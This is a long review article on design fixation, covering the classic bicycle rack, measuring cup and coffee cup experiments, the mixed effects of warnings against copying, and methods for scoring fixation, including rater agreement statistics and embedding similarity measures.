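# Design fixation: how example solutions shape what people and language models produce

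## The first experiments and what they showed

Design fixation is the tendency of people who have seen an example solution to reproduce its features, including its faults, in their own solutions. The engineer David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith named the effect in *Design Fixation* (1991), which reported four experiments with engineering students and practising engineers. They found that an example can narrow the range of ideas a designer considers. This matters for designers, who routinely look at existing products before starting a new one, and for teachers, who use worked examples to get students started, because both assume that examples help. Researchers in engineering, psychology and education have since published many studies of when and why fixation happens, and some of the more recent work concerns people who design with generative AI.

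For one problem, Jansson and Smith asked participants to design a disposable coffee cup that would not spill, and told them not to use straws or mouthpieces. Some participants had only the written brief, while others also had a picture of a cup that had a straw and a mouthpiece and could leak. Those who had the picture tended to include the forbidden parts in their own designs.

Jansson and Smith defined design fixation as a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that restricts what conceptual design can produce, as quoted in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017). Conceptual design is the early stage of a project, when the designer decides how a thing will work in principle but not yet its dimensions or materials. *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025) quotes a second wording from Jansson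 and Smith's paper, a "blind, and sometimes counterproductive, adherence to a limited set of ideas". A fixated person stays close to a few ideas already in mind without noticing, and leaves other solutions unexplored.

Fixation in this sense is "blind", so a designer who studies an example and decides to keep part of it is not fixated. Crilly and Cardoso note that some later definitions require the result to be harmful, while others require only a lack of intention. They leave harm out of their own definition because it depends on who is judging. Some writers have also extended the term to people who know they are holding on to an old idea. Following an earlier review, *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) separates unconscious adherence to a past design, which Jansson and Smith set out to study, from the conscious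 dismissal of new ideas and from a deliberate policy of sticking to what a company knows.

### The experimental pattern

Crilly (2019), in *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, describes the 1991 study as the first laboratory experiment of its kind, and most later researchers have kept its design. Each participant works alone on the same written brief and tries to produce as many solutions as possible. The control group gets only the brief, while the other group also gets a picture of an example solution. Afterwards the researchers count how often the example's features appear in each group's sketches.

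Some people will draw a bicycle rack on the roof of a car whether or not anyone has shown them one, so a control group is needed as a baseline. The relevant measure is how much more often the feature appears among people who saw the example than in the control group. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, called this difference a conformity effect.

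In a small later experiment, *Idea Fixation in Design*, Cardoso and Badke-Schaub (2009) asked industrial design students for devices to fetch a book from a high shelf. Eight students had only the brief, and eight also had a picture of a hand-held grabber. Students with the picture drew an average of 4.9 ideas that used a hand tool, against 1.9 in the control group. They also drew more ideas altogether, 11.4 each against 7.0, although that difference could have been chance. The share of ideas that used a hand tool therefore rose from about 27% to about 43%, a much smaller increase than the raw counts suggest.

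Even a proper comparison of shares cannot distinguish fixation from sensible borrowing, since a student who sees a clever hinge in a picture and uses it has learned something. Jansson and Smith therefore chose examples with faults, some of which broke the brief. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, regard this as the study's main innovation. They argue that many creative solutions borrow something useful from an earlier one, so distance from the example is a poor measure, whereas a designer gains nothing by copying a fault.

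Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly explain in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* that researchers have also treated the copied faults as evidence that the copying was unintended. That inference is weaker, because the sketches do not record what people were aware of while they drew. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) point out in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* that a designer may work on one part of a device and knowingly fill in the rest from the example, just to complete the drawing.

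The control group has its own weakness, because people who see no example soon have a first idea and can fixate on that instead. Leah, Daly and colleagues (2020), in *Design Fixation from Initial Examples*, gave half of a large group of beginning engineers an example and had the other half draw a design of their own first. All of them then generated ideas for 30 minutes. The students who started from their own design stayed closer to it than the others stayed to the example. So the standard comparison measures the effect of seeing one particular picture, and it can miss the control group's fixation on their own first ideas.

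### The rack, the measuring cup and the coffee cup

Jansson and Smith found the effect on four design problems, by Perttula and Liikkanen's count. Later researchers mostly describe and reuse three of them: a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for the blind and a spill-proof coffee cup. Howard and colleagues used these three in their own experiment, with the same example solutions and scoring. Their list of scored features shows what the researchers were looking for.

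The bicycle rack had to fit on a car and be simple to use. The example rack held the bicycles on top of the car, with suction cups and rails for the tyres, and it was very hard to mount a bicycle in the middle. The scorers counted designs that sat on top of the car, designs with suction cups and designs with tyre rails. Of the three problems, this is the one where designs could most easily match the example without copying, since a roof is a reasonable place for a bicycle. When Howard and colleagues ran all three problems with teams of master's students, they found especially heavy copying on the rack, but every team was given the examples, so they had no baseline for how many roof racks people would have drawn unprompted.

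For the measuring cup, participants had to design a device that a blind person could use to measure quantities when cooking. The brief required continuously variable amounts, but the example could measure only in fixed steps, so anyone who kept that principle failed a stated requirement. The example also lacked an overflow device, which would help a cook who cannot see the liquid level by dealing with the excess when they pour too much. Howard and colleagues scored designs on whether they worked in steps, lacked an overflow device, and closely resembled the example as a whole.

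The coffee cup had to be cheap, disposable and spill-proof. *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, a catalogue entry that credits the brief to Jansson and Smith, adds that the cup should be durable, work with one hand, and have no straw or mouthpiece. The example cup had a rotating mouthpiece that could leak when it was halfway between the top and bottom of the cup. The scorers looked for cups that leaked or had straws or mouthpieces.

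Most participants were senior mechanical engineering students, but Cardoso and Badke-Schaub note that one of the experiments used professional engineers.

### What the participants copied

On every problem, people who had seen the example used its features more often than the control group did. Perttula and Liikkanen stress that this held even for flawed features. The measuring cup is the clearest case, because the example measured in fixed steps, which was not what the brief asked for. Participants could have copied the steps because they didn't notice the conflict or because they couldn't think of anything else, and there is no way to tell which from the finished drawings.

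Oversight is a weaker explanation when participants had been warned. Crilly and Cardoso report that people kept repeating particular features of the examples after being told to avoid them. A participant who drew a straw on the coffee cup had already read that straws were not allowed. This is the most striking of the 1991 results but also the least consistent in later research, which has found that such warnings sometimes work and sometimes do not.

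The example also had no overflow device, and the designs of people who had seen it tended to lack one too. They couldn't have copied this omission by tracing a visible part. One reading is that they seem to have accepted the example as a list of what a measuring cup has to do, and overflow was not on the list. If so, a missing part may be harder to guard against than a bad one, because a reviewer can point to a straw in a design but not to a part that isn't there. The control group matters even more for this result than for the others, since many people would forget about overflow without seeing an example.

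Practising engineers showed the same pattern as the students, so fixation is not just a beginner's problem that a few years of work will cure. However, this conclusion rests on a single experiment within one profession, and attempts to repeat the finding with industrial designers have not always succeeded.

### Four scores for a set of ideas

Besides counting copied features, researchers often score sketches on four other measures, sometimes under different names.

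Fluency is the number of ideas a person produces. Variety, which some authors call flexibility, is the number of different kinds of idea. Someone who draws ten coffee cups that all rely on a hinged lid scores ten for fluency and one for variety. Novelty, or originality, is how rare an idea is, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measure it by how rarely other participants came up with the same type. Quality is how well an idea meets the brief. A cup that no one else thought of but that spills coffee when used has high novelty and low quality.

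Some of the four measures are easier to score than others. In *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly class the number of concepts, the number of types and the repetition of key features as relatively objective. They class ratings of novelty, feasibility and relevance as highly subjective, because these often depend on how a panel of experts interprets the terms. Planting a flaw in the example avoids some of this subjectivity, because anyone can see whether a cup has a straw.

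In the 1991 experiments, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues report, people who had seen an example produced about as many designs as people who had not, but their designs were less flexible and less original. Counting the designs would not have revealed this harm, yet Perttula and Liikkanen complain that later researchers have often measured only the count. They add that participants in such experiments typically stop after three or four ideas, so the results describe only the first minutes of a design session and leave it unclear whether the effect fades as people use up their obvious ideas.

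### Two questions left open

Jansson and Smith drew on older psychological work about people who get stuck on a practised method or an object's usual function, but they did not establish how fixation occurs. More immediately, there were two reasons to doubt the result itself.

One question was whether participants thought they were supposed to imitate the example. According to Condoor and LaVoie's *Design Fixation* (2007), the experimenters presented the drawing under the pretext of showing the format that solutions should take. A cooperative student might easily have concluded that it showed the sort of answer the experimenters wanted. The instruction to avoid certain features counts against this, but only for those features. Later researchers have introduced examples in different ways. Among the studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues compare, one used the example to illustrate what a sketch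 design is, and another told participants that it might be useful in solving the problem, which comes close to inviting them to copy it. In 1993, Smith and colleagues directly tested whether people conformed because they thought they were supposed to. They rejected that explanation because conformity did not fall when they asked people for ideas very different from the examples.

The other doubt was whether the effect reaches beyond engineers. Engineers learn their trade largely from existing machines, so the habit of reusing them might be peculiar to engineers. Smith and colleagues therefore gave 94 students from introductory psychology classes two tasks that need no technical knowledge. The students had 20 minutes to invent new toys and another 20 to invent creatures for an uninhabited planet much like Earth. Before each task, 50 of them looked at three examples for 90 seconds and then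 put them away, while the other 44 sat quietly. The example toys all involved a ball, vigorous physical activity and electronics. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

| Average per student | Control group | Saw examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toys drawn | 2.82 | 2.90 |
| Share of toys with a ball | 11% | 31% |
| Share with high physical activity | 23% | 39% |
| Share with electronics | 30% | 35% |
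| Creatures drawn | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| Share of creatures with antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Share with a tail | 15% | 37% |
| Share with four legs | 14% | 19% |

Students looked at the examples for a minute and a half and could no longer see them when they drew. Even so, conformity rose by 13 percentage points in each task, averaged over the three features, while the number of drawings hardly changed. The effect varied by feature, and for electronics the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the creatures drawn by students who had seen antennae still had none.

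None of these toys or creatures contained a planted fault, so the experiment could not show whether people outside engineering copy bad features as well as harmless ones. To test this, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, reused the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems with 89 undergraduates who had no design training. Students who saw a faulty example with a description of its elements scored significantly higher than the control group across five measures of fixation, two of which counted flaws in the designs. The fixation disappeared in another group that saw the same example with instructions to avoid its faults, contrary to what Jansson and Smith had found with engineers.

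## Copying known flaws despite warnings

Telling people not to copy is the easiest remedy for design fixation, and it should work if they copy through oversight or to please the experimenter. Researchers have tried many versions since 1991, with conflicting results. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite two studies in which such instructions reduced copying and two in which they failed, including Jansson and Smith's. The studies differed in the wording of their warnings, their tasks and their participants.

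### A request to be different

Smith and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind in the last of their three experiments with toys and imaginary creatures. For each student, they calculated the share of drawings with each of the three example features, and called the average of the three shares overall conformity. In the first experiment, seeing examples raised overall conformity from 22% to 35% for toys and from 11% to 24% for creatures. The copying worked against the task, which ruled out existing toys and animals and asked for as many new and different designs as possible.

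The second experiment, with 91 students, tested whether the effect fades. At the start, 66 students saw all six examples and 25 saw none. Everyone then spent 20 minutes on each task, so students who saw the examples began their second task 23 minutes after seeing the ones for it. For toys, conformity was 31% straight after the examples and 32% after the delay. For creatures, it was 42% without the delay and 26% with it. The control group, which had no examples to forget, also scored lower when creatures came second (10% against 19%), so much of the drop seems to come from the order of the tasks. Smith and colleagues found no significant weakening of the effect, but with so few students in the control group, they could easily have missed a moderate one. They suggested that they might find it after a longer delay.

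To study the students' motives, Smith and colleagues ran a third experiment with 80 students in four equal groups, using only the creature task. One group saw no examples, and another saw the examples without comment. After the third group saw the examples, the experimenters told them that such examples restrict people's creativity. They then instructed this group, "Try NOT to restrict your ideas," and asked for creatures as different as possible from the examples. They told the fourth group that the examples were some of the best ideas so far, and that similar ideas would be preferable, though not exact copies.

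| Average per student | Control group | Examples only | Examples and request to differ | Examples and request to conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures drawn | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| Share with antennae | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Share with a tail | 16% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Share with four legs | 13% | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Overall conformity | 16% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

Students who were asked for ideas different from the examples still conformed to them twice as much as the control group, and no less than students who saw the examples without comment. If students had been copying because they thought they should, this request should have removed the effect. Asking students to conform raised conformity significantly, so those who did not get that request had not already been trying their hardest to imitate. Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional and came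 from remembering the examples. The number of creatures did not differ significantly between the groups, so the instructions did not work by making students draw more or less.

The difference between seeing and not seeing examples, 25% against 16%, was only marginally significant in this experiment, and only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that examples can only raise the score. The first two experiments are better evidence that the effect exists. The comparison that matters most for warnings, 33% against 16%, was clearly significant, but about three quarters of that gap came from tails. The students knew that their creatures should be very different, but not which features would count. A student could draw a huge, winged, legless creature, reasonably think it unlike the examples, and still score for conformity because it had a tail. The rise under the request to conform is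 also weaker evidence than it seems, because students in the uninstructed group may have thought that some resemblance was welcome without trying to achieve it.

In *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) asked 332 people across four experiments to invent new words for English categories. Some participants saw example words with regular spelling patterns and were told to avoid using features of the examples, a more specific warning than simply asking them to be different. Their words still tended to follow the same patterns, whether they began at once or after a delay. However, a spelling pattern is harder to spot than a tail, so some of these people may not have recognised what they were supposed to avoid.

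### Naming the fault

A warning worked best in Chrysikou and Weisberg's study of undergraduates without design training, which used more explicit instructions. Fixation disappeared among students told to avoid the example's faults. The students worked one at a time, on camera, and after a practice problem said aloud what they were thinking as they designed.

Chrysikou and Weisberg then scored every student's designs on five measures, which they adapted from earlier work:

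- direct physical similarity to the example
- reuse of individual elements of the example
- similarity by analogy
- flaws that the experimenter had pointed out
- other flaws that the participants discovered for themselves

The students who fixated had a description of the example's flaws but no instructions to avoid them, and they reproduced those flaws. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that warning people about the flaws was not enough, and that the experimenters had to tell them not to repeat them. One possible reason is that people who learn that a cup leaks, but aren't told what to do about it, take the leak as an accepted limitation of such cups.

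The full publication, *Following the wrong footsteps* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2005), adds some evidence about how the students worked. The researchers used 176 records of students thinking aloud to examine why they referred to the examples. The students consulted the written problem but tended to follow the example even where it included something inappropriate, so simply failing to read the brief does not explain the copying. Because thinking aloud might have changed how people designed, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 60 people worked without it, and the results were in the same direction.

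According to the 2003 report, the instructions eliminated fixation, but the 2005 abstract claims only that they can diminish it. In either case, the instructions brought students back to the level of people who had seen no example. The measures covered only resemblance and flaws, so they cannot show whether students who avoided the flaws also had more original ideas.

### From forbidding to requiring

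In their third experiment, Smith and colleagues varied both the instructions and the description of the examples, which they called restrictive to one group and some of the best ideas to another. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore kept the description constant and varied only the instructions. They gave 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge ten minutes to think of ways to keep people from needing a series of larger bicycles as they grow up. A control group of 28 saw no example. The others saw either a modular bicycle with swappable parts or a telescopic one with extending parts, with a sentence presenting it as an example of how to lay out ideas. Most of these students then read one of four instructions about the example's features, and the rest read none. The table gives the share of ideas that included at least one of five physical features of the example.

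| Instruction about the example's features | Modular bicycle | Telescopic bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no example | 12% | 36% |
| Make sure you do not use them | 8% | 64% |
| Avoid using them | 21% | 38% |
| No instruction | 11% | 36% |
| Consider using them | 44% | 64% |
| Make sure you use them | 57% | 62% |

Encouragement clearly increased copying, and discouragement made no reliable difference. Students given no instruction used the example's features no more often than the control group, so there was no extra copying for a warning to remove. The result therefore does not establish that warnings are ineffective. The 64% under the strictest ban on telescopic features is also weak evidence that the ban backfired, because the researchers found no reliable difference between students with warnings and those without an instruction. They also note that extending parts were a common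 idea in every group.

The example did narrow the kinds of solutions students produced. Bicycles made up 60% of the control group's ideas and between 83% and 95% of the ideas in the groups that saw an example, whatever the instruction. The remaining ideas did not involve designing a bicycle. The warning did not prevent this narrowing because a student could avoid the features of the example bicycle and still draw another bicycle. The control group also produced more ideas, 2.4 per student compared with 1.3 to 1.6 in the other groups, although Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that it described many of them only in words, which takes less time than sketching.

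Some students may have avoided the example without being told to. Those who saw the telescopic bicycle produced fewer telescopic ideas, and more modular ones, than those who saw the modular bicycle. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the students could have done this deliberately, because they thought the example had already covered that solution or were suspicious about why they had been shown it. An average can hide this effect, since people who avoid an example offset those who are drawn to it.

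Two other studies in their review gave participants similar warnings but found different results. In a 2007 study, Perttula and Sipilä told participants that the examples should awaken thoughts but should not be reproduced as such, and participants still repeated features. In a 2010 study, Yilmaz and colleagues told participants to use the examples to understand a method but not to repeat them, and repetition fell. The phrase "as such" may have mattered, because it forbids only a complete copy and leaves people free to borrow parts.

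Perttula and Liikkanen, however, used nearly the same phrase and found no significant increase in copying. They gave eight mechanical engineering students four varied examples of automatic watering devices for house plants, printed on the back of the brief, and told them not to replicate the examples as such. These students did not use the examples' working principles significantly more often than eight students who had seen no examples. The researchers list the instruction as one of several possible reasons. Their students also saw several different solutions instead of one, worked on a problem with many easy answers, and produced about nine ideas each, more than in earlier studies. With eight people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest amount of copying.

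### Listing the ideas to avoid

A list of obvious ideas can show people what has already been done, if they know they are supposed to go beyond it. In an experiment at the University of Illinois at Chicago, 144 undergraduates had three minutes to think of creative uses for a car tyre. Half could see five common uses on the screen throughout: a swing, a seat, an exercise weight, a planter for flowers, and something to roll down a hill in. The researchers also told half of each group to avoid unoriginal ideas, which for those with the list meant the five uses on it.

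The students with both the list and the instruction produced the most original ideas, which the researchers defined as uses that made up no more than 1% of all responses. The other three groups did not differ significantly. Neither the list nor the general advice helped by itself, so the benefit seems to come from combining them. The evidence for this is inconclusive, though, because the test for an interaction between list and instruction did not reach significance.

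A second experiment with another 144 students replaced the written list with photographs of the same five uses. Students who saw the photographs without a warning had fewer original ideas than students who saw no photographs or instructions. Warning students to avoid the pictured uses brought originality back to about the level of that second group, but not above it. The warning also removed the harm without further benefit in Chrysikou and Weisberg's experiment, which used pictures too.

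These students had a simpler task than a designer because they could compare a whole idea, such as a swing, with a short list and reject it if it was listed. A designer who avoids copying an entire cup may still reuse its mouthpiece. Both experiments also used only one object, a tyre, which has a few very familiar uses that most people think of early.

A warning can also come after a person has had an obvious idea. *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation* (2017) tested this by asking participants how to drop an egg from a building without breaking it. Whenever participants gave a common type of solution, they were told to search for another path, and they then produced fewer typical solutions. With this kind of feedback, people don't have to recognise for themselves that an idea is common.

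### Good and bad examples

If copying were a sensible choice, people should copy good examples more than bad ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues list seven studies in which participants repeated features of flawed examples, so flaws don't always prevent copying. People may still copy good and bad examples at different rates. To find out, researchers would have to give one group a sound example and another group a faulty version of it, but most of the evidence here comes from comparing one faulty example with no example.

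People seem to copy an example more when they think highly of it. Cook (2002), in *How the Evaluation of Recent Experience Constrains Creative Activities*, found that participants copied common features most when they believed the examples came from highly credible sources. They may have decided to follow sources that seemed competent. Or they may have studied those examples more closely and remembered them better, in which case the copying could still be unintentional. The request to conform in Smith and colleagues' third experiment has the same ambiguity, because the students heard both that the examples were excellent and that their own work should be similar.

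### Why the warnings differ

The table compares the main tests of a warning. Its last column compares people who had both the example and the warning with people who had neither.

| Study | What the warning referred to | Reason given | Example in view during the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Similarity in general | Examples restrict creativity | No | More copying |
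| Chrysikou and Weisberg | Specific faulty elements | The elements were problematic | Supplied with the problem | No extra fixation |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Any feature of the example | None | On a sheet handed out with the brief | No reliable extra copying of features, but more bicycles |
| Perttula and Liikkanen | Copying an example as a whole | None | On the back of the brief | No significant extra copying |
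| Car tyre, written list | Five specific uses | The uses were unoriginal | Yes | More original ideas |

Warnings may work better when they are more specific. Whether they give a reason does not explain the pattern, since the warning in Smith and colleagues' experiment gave one and still failed. Someone who knows that the mouthpiece leaks can check a sketch for a mouthpiece, while someone asked only to be different has to guess what to change. The main evidence against specificity as the explanation is Jansson and Smith's coffee cup experiment, in which participants drew straws and mouthpieces even though the brief ruled them out.

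Keeping the example in view may help for a similar reason. Perttula and Liikkanen cite an experiment by Landau and colleagues in which people conformed less when the examples stayed in front of them. Designers working from memory may mistake an idea from the example for their own, an error they can catch when the example is visible. But the one clear failure in the table combined a vague warning with examples that had been taken away, so it is unclear from that result which mattered more.

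The results best fit the view that examples come to mind unintentionally, and that a warning helps when people can use it to notice a particular feature and keep it out of the final design. The evidence for this is moderate at best, because none of these experiments varied both the precision of the warning and the presence of the example while holding everything else constant. Another possible explanation is that people copy a flaw because nobody has told them not to, and stop once somebody does. That would explain Chrysikou and Weisberg's results equally well, but it doesn't explain why students copied tails after being asked directly to be as different as possible, so it can be at most a partial explanation.

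Differences between participants may also contribute to the disagreement. Chrysikou, Downie and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of learning preferences, perceptual differences, and cognitive control*, gave young adults design problems with and without pictorial examples, and tests of learning, perception and cognitive control (the ability to direct attention and hold back a habitual response). In preliminary results, differences in these abilities partly accounted for how much people fixated. If holding back a remembered idea takes cognitive control, the same warning could work for some people and fail for others, but the researchers did not test warnings.

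## Measuring fixation and telling it from sensible reuse

Whether researchers find fixation depends partly on what they count. The Cambridge students who got no instruction about the example bicycle would show no fixation if researchers counted copied features, but a good deal if they counted the kinds of solution. Researchers also need scores that distinguish fixation from sensible borrowing.

### From sketches to numbers

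Sketches make up most of the data in this field. Crilly (2019), in *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration*, observes that researchers tend to count and classify the ideas on paper instead of studying how participants arrived at them.

To score the sketches, researchers list the example's features, such as the suction cups on the bicycle rack. Raters then mark each feature as present or absent in every sketch, ideally without knowing which group drew it.

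Raters also have to decide what counts as one idea. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) counted solutions as one idea if they shared a mechanism and could fit into a single design. They counted alternatives for the same part as separate ideas. By this rule, a bicycle with an extending frame and an extending saddle post is one idea, while two alternative ways of lengthening the frame are two. When they recounted the ideas from an experiment that one of them had already published, they got different totals. Most other scores use the number of ideas as a denominator, so those scores change too.

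Two raters often score the same sketches so that researchers can check whether they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most for rare features. Suppose two raters each report suction cups in 10% of ideas. They would agree on 82% of ideas even if they marked them at random, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. When Vasconcelos and colleagues rated how detailed each idea was, their kappas, which gave partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. A high kappa shows that two raters applied a rule in the same way, but the rule may still have little to do with fixation.

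| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features repeated | Share of a group's ideas that contain a given feature of the example | Misses copying of the general approach |
| Share of the example's features | Features present in an idea, divided by all features on the list | Gives trivial and central features equal weight |
| Number of ideas | All ideas, or all ideas after removing repeats | Falls when people draw in more detail |
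| Number of categories | Different kinds of solution that a person produces | Depends on how broad the categories are |
| Rarity | One minus the share of participants with the same type of idea | Rewards rare ideas that do not work |

Researchers can calculate a rate over all of a group's ideas or average the rates of its members. The first method gives more weight to people who produce many ideas. In one of the control groups that Vasconcelos and colleagues studied, 51% of all ideas consisted only of text, but the average student's share was 43%.

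### Excess copying and selectivity

For any one feature, the basic quantity is the difference between the two groups:

excess copying = rate of the feature with the example − rate of the feature in the control group

This is the conformity effect for a single feature. The following invented figures show what it can and cannot reveal. Suppose an example bicycle rack has a useful feature, an arm that swings down for easy loading, and a flaw, a middle place that is very hard to reach.

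| Invented data | Control group | Saw the example | Excess copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful feature (swinging arm) | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Flawed feature (hard-to-reach place) | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Excess copying is 30 percentage points for both features. The arm alone might suggest that people learned from the example, and the middle place alone that they fixated on it. The gap between the two excesses shows whether people copied selectively. Here it is zero, so people took up the flaw as readily as the improvement. If use of the flawed feature had risen only from 10% to 15%, the gap would be 25 points, and most of the copying would look like sensible borrowing.

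Whether copying looks selective can depend on the scale. The example raised the share of racks with the useful arm from 40% to 70%, and the share with the flaw from 10% to 40%. The useful arm therefore made half of its possible gain (30 of 60 points) and the flaw only a third (30 of 90), which looks like mild selectivity. Yet the flaw became four times as common and the useful arm less than twice as common, which suggests the opposite. Researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results, and report all four rates.

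The gap is also harder to estimate than either excess. With 50 people in each group, each drawing one rack, and the two features varying independently, the margin of error on the gap would be about plus or minus 24 points.

Even a precise estimate showing that people copy flawed and useful features equally often would not prove fixation, because people may not recognise the flaws. Researchers can check this by asking similar people to find the faults in the example. They also need useful and flawed features that are about equally noticeable. Otherwise, people may copy the useful ones more often because they are easier to see, which researchers could mistake for good judgment. This comparison does not show whether people who copy more produce better designs.

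### Detail, sample size and unclear briefs

Many experiments have found that people who see an example produce fewer ideas, and researchers have generally blamed fixation. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that a detailed example leads people to draw in similar detail, which leaves time for fewer ideas.

They tested this by rescoring three earlier experiments. The first used the control group and one of the modular-bicycle groups from the Cambridge study. The other two took place at Delft University of Technology with master's students in industrial design. One reused the bicycle problem with a telescopic example, and in the other, students designed public transport for the year 2050.

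| Experiment | Time | Ideas per person: control group | Ideas per person: saw example | Text-only ideas: control group | Text-only ideas: saw example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, bicycle | 10 minutes | 2.39 | 1.48 | 51% | 3% |
| Delft, bicycle | 30 minutes | 10.33 | 8.47 | 8% | 0% |
| Delft, transport (picture as example) | 45 minutes | 5.94 | 5.95 | 1% | 0% |

In the Cambridge experiment, the control group's extra ideas were all text. Its 28 students produced 32 ideas that combined a sketch with writing, while the 27 students who saw the example produced 39. On a five-point scale for detail, the control group averaged 2.70 and the example group 3.67. The pattern was weaker in the first Delft experiment and absent in the second. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the difference appears mainly when time is short and participants are not used to sketching.

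The trade-off between number and detail does not depend on seeing an example. Among all participants in the transport experiment, those with more ideas gave less detail, with correlations of −0.63 for writing and −0.70 for drawing. If people who see an example produce fewer ideas, that is therefore weak evidence that the example blocked their thinking, unless they worked in similar detail to the people who saw none.

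The amount of detail in a response can also distort the count of copied features. The words "a bicycle that grows with its owner" show no features of a telescopic bicycle, but a careful drawing of the same idea might show several. An example could therefore raise the score simply by making people draw more. To prevent this, researchers can give every participant the same template to fill in, or redraw all the ideas in one style before rating them.

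Small samples make all of these measures less reliable. The first Delft experiment had 15 people in each group, and the difference of almost two ideas per person was not statistically significant. If the true difference were that large, an experiment of that size would detect it less than a quarter of the time. A reliable test would need about 75 people per group.

Researchers also tend to use several measures of fixation. Chrysikou and Weisberg used five, as did an experiment with engineering faculty. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%, though it is lower when the measures overlap. The review *Inspiration and fixation* compared 25 studies with similar designs and found that they manipulated 14 different variables and that their methods and results varied widely. When two studies report different results, it is therefore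 hard to tell whether their findings about fixation conflict or whether they only measured it differently.

Unclear briefs also make fixation harder to measure. Participants in the two bicycle experiments were asked for as many ideas as possible, while those in the transport experiment were asked for as many different ideas as possible. Small variations on one design help meet the first request, but the second discourages them. If a brief asks only for a rack that works, copying a proven part is a reasonable answer. A score that penalises resemblance then measures how participants interpreted the task as much as how freely they thought. Crilly and Cardoso suggest asking people to redesign an existing product, which gives them a natural reason to look at the example.

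### Computer tasks with a best answer

In an open-ended task, it is unclear whether a participant overlooked a solution or rejected it. Neroni and colleagues addressed this with a computer game in which 36 people with engineering training designed ten bridges. Each bridge had to carry a train at the lowest possible cost. Software recorded every part the players added or removed, and the game calculated the price.

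One group practised a single method, as in older experiments on Einstellung, which means persisting with a practised method when a better one is available. Nobody in either group saw an example. The practice group's first five bridges stood up only if they used every anchor point. Four later bridges could stand on fewer points for less money. The control group built the same ten bridges in a different order, starting with one whose budget was too small to use every anchor point.

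In the practised group, 15 of 18 people (83%) used the costlier method on at least one of the four later bridges, compared with 8 of 18 (44%) in the control group. The practised group used it on 47% of these bridges and the control group on 18%, a difference of 29 points. Everyone in the practised group could build the small-budget bridge when they reached it, so they were able to use the cheaper method. Half of the practised group said they had designed automatically, compared with 2 of 18 in the control group. Sketching studies rarely have such direct evidence that people overlooked an alternative they could have used.

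The experiment also has weaknesses. Using every anchor point raised the lowest possible cost by only 3% to 8%, so the players had little reason to look for something better. The control group was not a neutral baseline either, since Neroni and colleagues acknowledge that its first, small-budget bridge may have trained people to look for very cheap designs. The practised group spent about $2,600 more per bridge on average, but the choice of anchor points need not have added more than $2,500 to any bridge, so some of the difference probably came from thrift in the control group. The task also measures persistence with a method inside a narrow problem, so it cannot replace experiments in which people invent a new kind of device.

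### Automated similarity scores

Rating ideas by hand is slow, and researchers increasingly use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns a text or picture into a long list of numbers, and items with similar content should get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, x and y, by their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction, and it should be much lower for unrelated items. To measure fixation, researchers can calculate each idea's similarity to the example, then subtract the control group's average from the average for the people who saw the example. Comparing the ideas with one another measures their variety instead.

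The meaning of a similarity score depends on the brief. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople on two tasks, reproducing a reference image and making a different image. The researchers used the same similarity score for both, so a high value counted as success in the copying task and as failure in the creative one.

Embeddings are poor at detecting a difference in one part of a design, such as a mouthpiece on a cup, and planted flaws are often of this kind. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 12 engineers which of two variants was more like an original idea, on four problems, including the measuring cup for the blind. Embeddings of the whole text matched the engineers' majority choice 51% to 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and an enhanced version reached 56%.

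Accuracy varied widely around these averages. When neither variant kept the original's concrete parts and only one kept its main mechanism, the whole-text embeddings were right 94% of the time. When both kept the mechanism and only one kept a supporting part, they were right 5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the errors in the second case were systematic, perhaps because of how the language model worded the variants.

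Yang and colleagues' method uses a language model to split each idea into purposes, mechanisms and concrete parts, and compares these separately. It matched the engineers 87% of the time. However, the researchers had built the variants to differ in these same respects, so the method may do less well on ordinary designs.

Text length is another source of error in similarity scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 online comments to different lengths. With the language model DeBERTa, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Of two models trained to compare sentences, one was hardly affected, while the other's average rose from 0.452 to 0.612. An example that makes people write more could therefore raise their similarity scores without narrowing their ideas.

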